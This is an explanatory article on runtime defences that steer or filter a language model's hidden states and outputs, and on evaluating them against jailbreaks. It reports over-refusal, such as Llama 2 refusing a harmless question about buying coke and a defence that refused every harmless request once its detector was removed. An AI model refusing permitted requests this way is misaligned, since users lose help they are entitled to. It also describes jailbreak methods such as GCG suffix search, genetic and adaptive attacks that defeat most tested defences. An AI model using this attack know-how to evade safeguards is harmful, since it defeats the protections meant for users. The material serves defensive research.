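# Runtime defences that confine a language model's states or outputs to a safe region, and how they withstand gradient-based jailbreaks

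## What is a runtime output constraint, and what is a gradient-based jailbreak?

A runtime output constraint limits what a language model can write while it is running, without altering the model itself. Developers add such constraints because models trained to refuse dangerous requests will still comply with some inputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, and programs search for others. One family of these programs guides the search with gradients, which are slopes computed from the model's arithmetic.

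### One token, from input to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a harmless question such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", software splits the text into tokens, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2. Each layer takes the lists from the layer below, mixes information between tokens and outputs a new list for every token.

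The list at one layer for one token is called a hidden state. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) writes the hidden states of a $T$-token prompt at layer $\ell$ as a table $H^{(\ell)}$ with $T$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the length of each list. The last row, $h_\ell = H^{(\ell)}_T$, is the hidden state of the last token. Defences often work on this row because it contains context from the whole prompt and the next token depends on it.

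After the top layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while other rules draw at random according to the probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the process, so a 300-token answer takes 300 rounds.

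A constraint can act at three places along this route, and the earliest is the hidden states. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduces a defence called SaP. It runs the model up to a chosen layer and checks whether the hidden state lies in a safe region learned from examples labelled safe or unsafe. If the state lies outside, SaP replaces it with a nearby state inside; otherwise, it leaves the state unchanged. The remaining layers then process this state, and the model picks its next token in the usual way.

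The next place is the choice of token. Here the layers run undisturbed, but a rule or a second model strikes candidates off the list before the decoding rule picks one. Mia and colleagues describe a version called safe decoding, in which a safety classifier blocks unsafe tokens. It slows generation down and is only as good as its classifier. (They file it under defences that act on outputs after generation, although it works before each token exists. Taxonomies in this field don't quite line up.)

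The last place to apply a constraint is the finished text, where a filter checks the complete answer before the user sees it and withholds or changes it. When *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field, companies used input and output filtering more than any other defence in production.

A filter on finished text judges exactly what the user would read, but it can't act until the model has written the answer. A constraint on hidden states can intervene before a harmful word appears, though it relies on numbers that are only statistically related to the eventual text.

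### How a constraint differs from safety training and from an alarm

Safety training changes the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. Developers show the model examples of good and bad responses and adjust the weights until it refuses what they want it to refuse. A runtime constraint leaves the weights alone, so a developer can add, tune or remove it without retraining the model. Most of the models in these experiments have already had some safety training, so a success rate for the defended model reflects both layers of protection and is hard to interpret without the undefended model's rate for comparison.

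A detector also differs from a constraint in that it classifies without correcting anything. For example, Mia and colleagues' GUARD-SLM runs the prompt through the model once and passes the last token's hidden state at one layer to a classifier trained on benign and jailbreak prompts. If the classifier flags the prompt, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the model answers as it would without the defence.

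Chen and colleagues used the same learned region to correct hidden states and, for comparison, to detect and reject requests. A detector that triggers a refusal also limits output, in an all-or-nothing way, so the line between detectors and constraints is a little blurry. The practical difference is that a detector that misjudges a harmless request denies the user the whole answer, while a mistaken correction may still leave the user with an answer, perhaps a distorted one.

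### Gradients, and an attack that uses them

A gradient is a list of slopes. Suppose a score $s$ depends on two inputs through $s = 3x_1 - x_2$. Its gradient is $(3, -1)$: raise $x_1$ by 0.01 and the score rises by 0.03; raise $x_2$ by 0.01 and it falls by 0.01. In a neural network the slopes change from point to point, so the gradient predicts the effect of small steps only:

$$s(x + \delta) \approx s(x) + \nabla s(x) \cdot \delta$$

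Developers use gradients in training to calculate how the model's error would change if they nudged each weight. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and calculate how the output would change with each part of the input. One calculation shows which way to adjust each input number, and it takes far less computation than trying the changes one by one.

This works very well on images, where pixel values vary almost smoothly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that gradient methods apply to images directly. Text is harder because tokens are discrete. No token lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so swapping one for the other is a large change, and a gradient is poor at predicting the effect of large changes.

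Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) gets around this by using the gradient only to shortlist candidates. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced the method, which attaches a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to a request. In each round, the program uses the gradient to estimate which token substitutions in the suffix are promising, runs the model on some of them to measure their actual effect, and keeps the best one. "Greedy" refers to keeping the best candidate each round, and "coordinate" to changing one position at a time.

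The paper was alarming because its attacks transferred to other models. The researchers optimised suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, an open model whose gradients anyone can compute. The same suffixes also drew objectionable content from the public interfaces to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, where the attackers could not see gradients.

GCG takes a lot of computation, though. By the figures in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the original method needs about a quarter of a million queries to the model to produce one 20-token suffix. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend searching over text directly.

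Several kinds of search do that. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate prompts, varies them and combines the ones that score best. In reinforcement learning, a second language model proposes prompts, and training adjusts its weights to favour those that score highly. Both methods need only some measure of how close each attempt came to succeeding, not the target model's gradients. People also write jailbreaks by trial and error, and according to Nasr and colleagues they routinely outdo the automated methods.

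By their account, a few lines of gradient code broke image-recognition defences better than any person could, which is unusual in computer security, where people normally find the best attacks. Researchers later applied the same tools to language models, but they worked less well on text. GCG, a famous gradient-based attack on language models, is therefore quite possibly a weak test of a defence.

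### What the attacker can see, and what the attacker does with it

White-box access means access to a model's weights, hidden states and gradients. GCG needs it, at least on some model similar to the target. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who also see the model's scores or probabilities from those who see only the generated text. NIST uses "grey-box" for everything between full knowledge and almost none.

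An attacker may have all of Llama 2's weights but know nothing about the runtime defence that confines its states or outputs to a safe region. Papers use "white-box attack" both for this situation and for one where the attacker also has access to the defence, and the difference is large. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design of the whole system, because a protection that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out.

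Attacks can be static or adaptive, depending on what the attacker did rather than what their access allowed. A static attack is prepared in advance, usually against the undefended model, and then replayed against the defended one. An adaptive attack is optimised against the defended system itself. Developers can use static tests, which are easy to run and repeat, to check whether known jailbreaks still work, but not to find out what happens when an attacker responds to the defence.

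Nasr and colleagues define "adaptive" more strictly than this. They require attackers to adapt their strategy to how the defence works and to use a lot of compute, so running unmodified GCG against a defended model does not count. By their standard, many evaluations that involve fresh optimisation are still weak.

### Keeping score

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a harmful behaviour $y$, an attack method $g$ that produces test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and a target model $f$:

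$$\mathrm{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's response, up to $T$ tokens long, and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. If seven of a hundred attempts produce harmful responses, the ASR is 7%.

Changing the response length $T$ or the classifier $c$ can change the measured success rate considerably. When Mazeika and colleagues varied only the response length, the phrase-matching success rates from earlier papers changed by up to 30%. Many earlier classifiers also misjudged simple but unusual responses, such as one that opens with a refusal and then complies. Success rates from two papers are comparable only if both use the same $T$ and $c$, which was rare before 2024.

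HarmBench was an attempt to standardise these evaluation choices. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 text-only and 110 involving images, in areas such as cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological weapons. It sets the response length at 512 tokens and reserves 410 behaviours for testing, which developers may not use to tune attacks or defences. In the first large comparison, of 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, no attack or defence was uniformly effective.

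A model that refuses everything would score a perfect 0% on HarmBench, so a defence also needs a test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones on the surface, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The largest Llama 2 chat model refused one of the safe prompts, the question about the can of coke, apparently taking "coke" for the drug. With its original system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text), that model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. The weights were identical in both runs, so a run-time change alone can greatly affect over-refusal.

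Two further tests check whether a defence has damaged the model's general ability. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In the paper's set-up, the model writes no explanation, and its answer is whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. With four options, guessing scores 25%. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, which has about 8,500 school-level word problems, each needing two to eight steps of arithmetic.

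MMLU no longer separates the best models. Several now score above 90, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no reported MMLU score for recent frontier releases such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. This matters less for defence papers, which use MMLU to compare one small model before and after adding a defence.

When testers score MMLU from a single answer token, a constraint that intervenes at every token has little opportunity to do harm. GSM8K is the more demanding test because its solutions run over many tokens. Cobbe and colleagues observed that, with the models of their day, solutions that went off course quickly became unrecoverable. Reporting only MMLU scores may therefore hide damage to longer answers.

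### Two readings of a low success rate

A 2% success rate for GCG on HarmBench against a defended model could mean either that the constraint leaves almost no inputs that lead to harmful outputs, or that many such inputs exist but GCG failed to find them.

Gradient-based attacks and other attacks can have very different success rates on the same model. Mia and colleagues ran nine attacks on seven small models with no runtime defence. On Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, the gradient-based attack GCG succeeded 0% of the time, while AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm, succeeded 100% of the time. Testing with GCG alone would have made both models look safe. The zero for Vicuna is odd because GCG's inventors optimised their suffixes on that model family, and it probably reflects how the attack was run more than anything about Vicuna.

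Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The twelve include protective prompts and models retrained on attack examples, so for hidden-state constraints the result is only a warning about test methods. The warning is particularly relevant to these constraints because they change the computation from which an attacker derives gradients. A defence can make those gradients useless to the attacker even though inputs that defeat it still exist, which is called gradient masking.

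## How are a model's internal states moved into a safe region?

A list of numbers can be treated as a point in space, just as two coordinates fix a point on a map. A hidden state in the smallest Llama 2 model is a list of 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where distances and angles work the same way as on a map. Published methods differ mainly in the shape of the region they treat as safe and in who decided where it lies.

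### Capping one direction

The simplest safe region has one flat boundary. Choose a direction $v$, written as a list of numbers with length 1, and measure how far each state $h$ extends along it with the inner product $\langle h, v\rangle$: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The region contains every state that extends at least as far as some threshold $\tau$. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use this region in a method they call activation capping, which updates a state by

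$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the state already reaches $\tau$, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Otherwise the formula adds exactly the missing amount along $v$.

Take $h = (1, 2)$, $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 3$. The state extends 1 along $v$, so the minimum is $1 - 3 = -2$, and the new state is $(1, 2) + 2 \cdot (1, 0) = (3, 2)$. The second number stays at 2. No other point in the region lies closer to $(1, 2)$, so the cap is a projection, which means replacing a point outside a region with the nearest point inside it. A state of $(4, 2)$ would pass through untouched. ("Capping" is an odd word for enforcing a minimum. Writing max in place of min gives a ceiling instead.)

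Plain steering adds the same multiple of $v$ to every state at every token, whether or not it is needed, while a cap corrects only the states that fall short. The cap also erases how far short they fell, which affects an attacker's gradients.

What counts as safe depends on the direction $v$. Lu and colleagues chose theirs to keep a model in character as the helpful Assistant that its developers trained it to be, and did not derive it from a list of harmful topics. They used a language model to help draw up 275 other roles, such as gamer and oracle. Each target model answered 240 questions under five prompts per role, and also answered them as itself. A judge model picked out the answers in which the target fully took on the role. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, is computed at each layer as the model's average hidden state when answering as itself minus its average over the roles.

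Safe therefore means "like the Assistant", which is related to harmlessness but isn't the same thing. Lu and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between a model's position on the axis in one turn of a conversation and its rate of harmful answers in the next. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Far from that end, harm also depended on the role the model played. A model playing a demon produced more harm than one playing an angel, though the two roles are at similar distances from the Assistant.

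To set $\tau$, they measured how far 912,000 of these responses extended along the axis and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as the cap. The 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful answers and preserving ability. They report that the average Assistant response also lies near the 25th percentile, which is slightly puzzling because the axis is constructed so that the Assistant scores higher than the average role. If that is right, the cap would act routinely, since roughly half of the Assistant's ordinary responses would start out below $\tau$ and get a small push.

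Capping had useful effects only when applied to several layers at once. The best settings covered 8 adjacent layers out of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 out of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, all in the middle to late part of the model. This is probably because each layer adds its own output to the state it receives, so if only one layer is capped, later layers can push the state back below the threshold.

### Deleting a direction

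A cap makes sure there is enough of something good. One can also pick a direction associated with harm and delete it. If $r$ is that direction, the formula is

$$h' = h - r\,(r^\top r)^{-1} r^\top h$$

The product $r^\top h$ measures how far the state extends along $r$, and the factor $(r^\top r)^{-1}$ cancels the effect of $r$'s length. With $h = (1, 2)$, the result is $(0, 2)$ whether $r$ is $(1, 0)$ or $(2, 0)$. If $r$ is a matrix with one direction per column, the formula removes the state's component in the subspace those directions span, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

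The safe region is now a flat sheet with no thickness. Almost no state lies exactly on it, so deletion changes nearly every state, including harmless ones, by the size of its component along $r$. Designers must therefore decide separately whether to apply the formula, and two defences for vision-language models, which take images as well as text, use different rules for this.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) observed in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that images weaken refusals. Attaching even a blank image to harmful text requests raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's jailbreak rate by about 28%. The jailbroken answers often contained warnings about what they explained, and the model's internal states for harmful requests remained easy to tell apart from those for harmless ones. Wei and colleagues concluded that the model still detects the harm, but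 the image shifts its hidden state away from the states that lead to refusal.

Their defence, JRS-Rem, removes that shift. They averaged the hidden states of 50 requests that the model had answered and 50 that it had refused, all harmful, and took the direction $d$ from the refusal average to the jailbreak average. To decide which was which, they used a list of refusal phrases and two judge models, and dropped any example on which the three disagreed. At run time, JRS-Rem runs the prompt with and without its image and compares the last token's hidden state in the two runs:

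$$\hat{h} = h - s\,d, \qquad s = (h - h_{\text{text}})^\top d$$

JRS-Rem differs slightly from full deletion because it subtracts only the part of the state's component along $d$ that the image caused. The corrected state therefore has the same component along $d$ as it would for the text alone. On a prompt without an image, JRS-Rem subtracts nothing and so offers no protection.

The correction applies only if the shift towards $d$ makes up a large enough share of the whole shift, which Wei and colleagues measure as $s$ divided by the length of $h - h_{\text{text}}$. They set the threshold at 0.2 because jailbreaks tended to score above 0.3 and harmless inputs below 0.1. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, lowering the threshold to 0 barely improved safety and reduced the model's score on a set of science questions from 64.0 to 59.3, while a threshold of 0.2 left it unchanged. JRS-Rem applies the correction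 only once, at the first token of the answer.

The protection seems to depend on the direction removed, but not on the particular harmful requests used to compute it. Removing an equally large component along a random direction had almost no effect on jailbreaks, while directions computed from two other collections of harmful requests protected the model about as well as the original.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (Fu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, a method that deletes a whole subspace from the output of the feed-forward blocks in the model's middle layers. Fu, Lou and colleagues chose these blocks by disabling parts of the model and measuring how attack success changed. The middle layers affected it most, and within them the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, mattered more than the attention blocks,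 which mix information between tokens.

To find the harmful directions, Fu and colleagues collected activations from malicious and benign inputs and computed how widely each group spreads in every direction. These spreads form two tables, $C_m$ for malicious and $C_b$ for benign. The directions they want solve

$$C_m u = \lambda\, C_b u$$

where $\lambda$ is the ratio of the malicious spread to the benign spread along $u$. They keep the few directions with the largest ratios. Before doing this they subtract each group's own average, so the difference between the averages, which is all that JRS-Rem uses, plays no part. A direction that separated the two groups perfectly would not make the list if both groups were equally spread along it.

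With the chosen directions as the columns of a table $U$, CARE computes

$$h' = (I - UU^\top)\,h + \beta\, UU^\top h_{\text{benign}}$$

The first term removes the activation's component in the harmful subspace, and the second adds back a scaled amount of what a benign activation has there, to limit the damage to ordinary abilities. The removal matches the general formula above only if the columns of $U$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, which CARE's way of computing $U$ doesn't guarantee by itself. If they aren't, $I - UU^\top$ can overshoot. For example, if $U$ had the single column $(2, 0)$, it would send $(1, 2)$ to $(-3, 2)$, changing the harmful component from 1 to -3 instead of 0.

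CARE applies this correction twice, once with a subspace from image tokens and once with a subspace from text tokens. It then takes a weighted average of the two corrected states, giving more weight to whichever correction moved the state further. Its equations contain no threshold, so it corrects every activation in the chosen layers, and general ability drops slightly (by about 6% for one model on MM-Vet, a demanding test of combined image and text skills). As with JRS-Rem, a random subspace gave no protection.

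To define "harmful" for images in CARE, Fu and colleagues compared attack images that had led to harmful answers with ordinary photographs from a standard collection. This comparison is less well controlled because attack images often contain printed text or artificial noise, so the subspace may partly capture how such images look rather than the requests they contain.

### Many walls: the Safety Polytope

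A single boundary can't separate many different kinds of harm very well. SaP, the method of Chen and colleagues, short for Safety Polytope, uses several dozen. Each boundary defines a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat wall:

$$\phi_k^\top f \le \xi_k$$

Here $f$ is the point to test, $\phi_k$ sets the direction the wall faces and $\xi_k$ sets its position. (The safe region in activation capping is also a half-space.) A polytope is the overlap of several half-spaces, as a room is the space on the inner side of all its walls. Each wall of the polytope is called a facet. A state is safe only if it satisfies all $K$ inequalities.

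Chen and colleagues took the idea from research on decision problems with constraints, which had shown that examples of safe behaviour are enough to construct a polytope (a region with flat walls) containing only safe behaviour. The exact construction is infeasible for language models because the standard algorithm takes time that grows like $N^{d/2}$ for $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions, and with 4,096 dimensions the exponent is 2,048. Chen and colleagues instead trained the walls as a classifier, which is fast but does not guarantee that everything inside is safe. The trained polytope classified about 91% of held-out states from Llama 2 correctly.

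SaP puts its walls among 16,384 features computed from the hidden state. A concept encoder produces this longer list by multiplying the state by a learned matrix and setting every negative result to zero. A penalty during training keeps most features near zero for any given input. SaP uses the encoder because the same numbers in a hidden state often respond to several unrelated ideas, and a wall built on those numbers would lump the ideas together. Because negative values are set to zero, walls that are flat among the features generally have folds when traced back to the hidden states. SaP has to search for the nearest safe state, which a cap finds with a one-line formula.

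#### Training from labels

For the steering experiments, Chen and colleagues took the three attack methods that worked best against each model, ran 80% of their attack strings and stored the hidden state at layer 20 for every token the model wrote. They labelled every token in an answer "unsafe" if the answer counted as harmful and "safe" if it did not, so "safe" in effect means that the attack failed. These labels are crude for single tokens, because the word "the" is no more dangerous in one answer than in another, although its hidden state does carry context from the text before it.

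Training then adjusts the walls and the encoder to make the following sum small:

$$\sum_{\text{safe } i}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\kappa + \phi_k^\top f_i - \xi_k\big]_+ \;+\; \sum_{\text{unsafe } i} \big[\kappa - \phi_{z(i)}^\top f_i + \xi_{z(i)}\big]_+$$

The brackets $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ keep positive values and turn negative ones into zero. A safe example adds to the sum for each wall unless it lies inside that wall by a margin $\kappa$. An unsafe example is checked against only one wall, $z(i)$, and adds to the sum unless it lies outside that wall by the same margin. Two further penalties keep the features sparse and the walls' coefficients small.

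If $z(i)$ is always the wall that the example violates most, a few walls can end up with all the unsafe examples. The training software therefore moves some of these examples at random to other walls that they also violate, until they are spread reasonably evenly.

#### Correcting a state

For each token, SaP takes the hidden state $h_0$ at layer 20 and looks for the replacement $h$ that solves

$$\min_h\ \lVert h_0 - h \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi_k^\top E(h) \le \xi_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

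where $E$ is the concept encoder. The distance $\lVert\,\cdot\,\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute changes in all the entries, so moving from $(1, 2)$ to $(3, 2)$ costs 2. If $h_0$ already satisfies every inequality, the best replacement is $h_0$ itself.

In practice Chen and colleagues solve this only approximately. They turn the constraint into a penalty and take 100 gradient steps per token to reduce

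$$\lVert h_0 - h \rVert_1 + \lambda_{\text{unsafe}} \sum_k \big[\phi_k^\top E(h) - \xi_k\big]_+ + \lambda_{\text{safe}} \sum_k \big[\phi_k^\top E(h) - \xi_k\big]_-$$

Each step goes through the small encoder rather than the language model, so it takes fairly little compute. But this version does not guarantee that the final state lies inside the polytope. The state can remain outside if the penalty is too weak or the steps run out. BarrierSteer, a defence built on control barrier functions, uses a different kind of correction for the same problem.

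The last term complicates the claim that SaP leaves safe states alone. The brackets $[\,\cdot\,]_-$ keep negative values, which occur on the inner side of a wall, so reducing this term moves the state further in. A state that is already safe would drift deeper into the polytope unless the software first checks whether it is inside and skips it. How much this matters depends on the model. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ to 0 for Ministral-8B and 0.0001 for Llama 2. For Qwen2-1.5B they set it to 5,000, against 10 for $\lambda_{\text{unsafe}}$, so the inward pull could dominate the other terms.

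A method that classifies safe and unsafe states more accurately does not necessarily steer them better. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary neural classifier of similar size on the same data as the polytope and used it to steer in the same way. On Llama 2 it classified states better than the polytope, at 97% against 91%, but its corrections stopped far fewer GCG attacks. They credit the polytope's geometry, which seems plausible, although a classifier's scores can also flatten out far from its boundary, leaving the search little gradient to follow.

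#### How many facets, and what they detect

Chen and colleagues varied the number of facets from 1 to 50 and ran seven HarmBench attack methods against each version. Adding facets helped at first, but the benefit levelled off at about 20 facets for Llama 2 and about 30 for Ministral and Qwen2. Many facets stayed inactive in training, so a polytope with 50 facets may have far fewer active ones.

Facets were also tested as classifiers on BeaverTails, a collection of 330,000 sentences that annotators marked as safe or unsafe in 14 categories of harm. Adding facets helped in some categories more than others. On Llama 2, one facet reached 94% accuracy for drug abuse, and more facets didn't improve on it. For misinformation, accuracy rose from 55% with one facet to about 75% with ten. On all categories together, the full polytope reached 82.2%, compared with 81.2% for a single facet. Extra facets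 seem to matter more for steering than for detection.

The facets came to specialise, although they were given no information about categories. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly each facet's violations were associated with each category. Without the concept encoder, a single facet, number 36, was strongly associated with eight categories. With the encoder, most strong associations linked a facet to only one category. They then masked the words around sensitive terms in the child abuse category and recorded how much each facet's response changed. Facet 7 reacted mainly to descriptions of kidnapping, facet 22 to sexual content, and facet 26 to bullying and, less strongly, to violence.

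This is decent evidence of specialisation, but Chen and colleagues scaled the associations so that the best facet for each category always scores 1, which hides whether any facet captures that category well. They also interpreted the facets of a polytope trained on BeaverTails sentences. The polytope that corrects states was trained on HarmBench attacks, so its facets may not have equally clear meanings.

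### Fewer planes, or cones

If many facets do nothing, fewer might be enough with a better starting point. To find one, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, kept SaP's half-spaces but replaced its encoder with a sparse autoencoder. This network turns a hidden state into a long list of mostly inactive features and is trained to reconstruct the original state from them. SaP's encoder isn't trained to reconstruct the state, so it can discard anything that doesn't help predict the labels.

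They then clustered the unsafe examples by these features and set up one plane facing each cluster, whereas SaP starts with planes facing in random directions. Further training adjusted the planes. They used the BeaverTails annotators' definition of "unsafe", as Chen and colleagues did when testing facets as classifiers, but trained a separate set of planes for each category.

On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, two planes worked best for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies from about 95% to 99%. One of the other categories needed three planes, and the results for the last are missing. With random starting directions on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the best number had ranged from 5 to 25. Uehara and colleagues take this as a sign that the boundary between safe and unsafe is simple once the features are right.

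The figure of two planes deserves some caution because the clustering step cannot produce a lower number. It picks the number of groups with a silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, and so requires at least two. The result therefore doesn't show that one plane would be too few. The reduction in planes also shrinks when a defence has to cover every kind of harm. Two planes for each of 14 categories make 28, about as many as SaP needs for all of them together, and Uehara and colleagues used 36 when they trained a single model for all categories. On the smaller model, two planes were also sometimes less accurate, reaching 83% for child abuse, against 93% with five randomly initialised planes.

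They also changed the shape of the boundary. If unsafe states fan out from a point in roughly one direction, a cone fits them more closely than a flat wall. A point $z$ is unsafe if it lies inside the cone, which is the case when

$$(z - a)^\top \hat{\phi} \;-\; \lVert z - a \rVert \cos\alpha \;>\; 0$$

where $a$ is the tip, $\hat{\phi}$ the axis and $\alpha$ the angle between the axis and the cone's side. At 90° the cosine is zero and the cone opens into a flat wall, so the half-space is a special case. The safe region is everything outside all the cones.

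Cones were hard to train. When the axis pointed the wrong way, training widened the cone to compensate, and a wide cone gave little information about how to correct the axis. The cone kept widening until its angle reached 90°, which made it a flat wall. In the models for separate categories, Uehara and colleagues avoided this by training the axis first, then the angle, then both together. In the single model for all categories, cones reached 95.6% accuracy, against 94.0% for flat walls. Uehara and colleagues attribute this small gap to a difference in scaling unrelated to shape.

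A third shape, the cylinder, failed in the same test. During training, 27 of 36 cylinders shrank to a radius of zero, which left only limits along the axis. An extra geometric parameter, such as a radius, helps only if the data have structure that matches it.

These results concern only detection. Uehara and colleagues describe how a flagged state could trigger a correction or a refusal, but they didn't steer any model or run any jailbreak against their planes and cones. A state inside the safe region would pass unchanged, as in SaP. It is unknown whether cones are good shapes for moving states. Their accuracy at detection isn't good evidence that they are, because the neural classifier that was more accurate than SaP's polytope steered badly.

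### A separate reference for each prompt

Every safe region described so far is fixed before the user types anything. In *NeuroArmor*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build a new reference for each prompt. They argue that a question about explosives and one about pasta produce very different hidden states for reasons unrelated to safety, so a prompt about explosives should be compared with safe prompts about explosives.

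NeuroArmor first writes three safe variants of the prompt. It reduces the request to a short summary of its topic and inserts this into fixed templates, such as an analysis of the risks, an explanation of why one would refuse, and a request for a lawful alternative. Lin and colleagues prepared variants in advance for 1,725 topics from a collection of jailbreaks, and 18% of the test prompts matched one of them exactly. For the rest, NeuroArmor shortens the user's text and checks it against a list of risky terms. It uses templates about safety if it finds any, and harmless ones otherwise, for instance a request for a concise answer. What counts as safe for each prompt therefore depends on the templates and word list that people wrote.

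The model then processes the original prompt and its variants, and NeuroArmor compares their hidden states at the last token in the model's final block. It uses a safety direction $v$, the average difference between the states of safe and harmful versions of the same requests. Writing $c(x)$ for how far prompt $x$ extends along $v$, one of the main measurements is the gap between the prompt and its variants $b_1, \dots, b_K$:

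$$\delta(x) = \Big|\, c(x) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} c(b_k) \,\Big|$$

A second measurement does the same with angles, and a third records how widely the prompt and its variants scatter. A one-class classifier, which learns the boundary of normal examples and flags anything outside it, uses all three measurements together. Lin and colleagues add fixed cut-offs for extreme values and simple rules that check for signs of disguised requests or of conversations that escalate over several turns.

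NeuroArmor changes the model's internal state only when its detector fires. It never intervened on MMLU, GSM8K or a programming test, so the model's scores were identical with and without it. The method depends on this selectiveness. When Lin and colleagues removed the detector and corrected every prompt, no attack succeeded, but the model also refused every harmless request.

NeuroArmor's detector learned what counts as "normal" from 5,215 training examples, of which 5,175 came from safe variants of malicious topics and only 40 from ordinary harmless prompts. These examples poorly represent harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and such prompts account for most of NeuroArmor's mistaken refusals.

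A flagged prompt goes down one of two branches. One leads to a refusal, and the other, for borderline requests that the variants suggest are harmless, leads to a helpful answer on the same topic. The edits themselves are simple. The basic one pushes the state along the safety direction, by an amount proportional to the state's own length. If the state points clearly the wrong way, NeuroArmor reflects it instead:

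$$h' = h - \lambda\, c\, v$$

If $\lambda = 1$ and $v$ has length 1, this deletes the component along $v$, as in the formula for removing a direction. NeuroArmor uses values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.8, usually above 1, so the state ends up on the safe side. For example, with $v = (1, 0)$ and $\lambda = 1.25$, the state $h = (-2, 2)$ becomes $(0.5, 2)$.

For some of the riskier prompts, it pushes the state slightly and then blends it with the average $\mu$ of the safe variants:

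$$h' = (1 - \beta)\,\tilde{h} + \beta\,\mu$$

Here $\tilde{h}$ is the state after the push, and $\beta$ is typically about 0.3 to 0.5 for a single question and much smaller in longer conversations. The push moves the state only a fraction $\beta$ of the way to the safe average, so the corrected state can still lie outside the range the detector accepts.

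## What do control barrier functions add, and what do they guarantee?

The corrections described so far depend on where a hidden state is. A control barrier function also accounts for where the state is heading. The idea comes from control engineering, and *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys its theory and uses in robotics.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

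Suppose a car is driving towards a wall, and let $b$ be the distance between them in metres. The car is safe as long as $b \ge 0$, but that rule alone is no use to the driver, who learns of a violation by hitting the wall. A barrier condition limits how fast $b$ may fall:

$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, b$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the car may approach at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away and 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away, and the limit is zero at the wall. If the condition always holds, $b$ never falls below $b(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which is always positive. Engineers call a region forward invariant if a trajectory that starts inside it stays inside.

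The function $b$ is a control barrier function only if every state has an available control that satisfies the inequality. For a car with weak brakes, $b$ might fail this test. If $b$ passes, an engineer can put a safety filter between the driver and the car. The filter forwards any command that satisfies the inequality and replaces any other with the closest command that does. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes using such filters to override or adjust a model's commands before a machine carries them out.

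The same inequality also applies outside the safe region. If $b$ is $-4$, it must rise by at least 2 per second, which moves the state back toward safety. A larger $\alpha$ therefore lets the state approach the boundary faster from inside, but requires it to return faster from outside.

An engineer can measure $b$ for a car and knows how the brakes affect it, but for a language model they have to learn $b$ from examples and make assumptions about how hidden states move.

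### Learning the barriers

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) learn barriers from layer-20 hidden states labelled answer by answer, the same kind of data that SaP uses. They kept 80 harmful behaviours for evaluation and ran nine attack methods from HarmBench on 320 others, which produced about 2.75 million labelled states per model. About 54% of Ministral-8B's states were unsafe, compared with under 4% of Llama 2's, because far fewer attacks succeeded against Llama 2.

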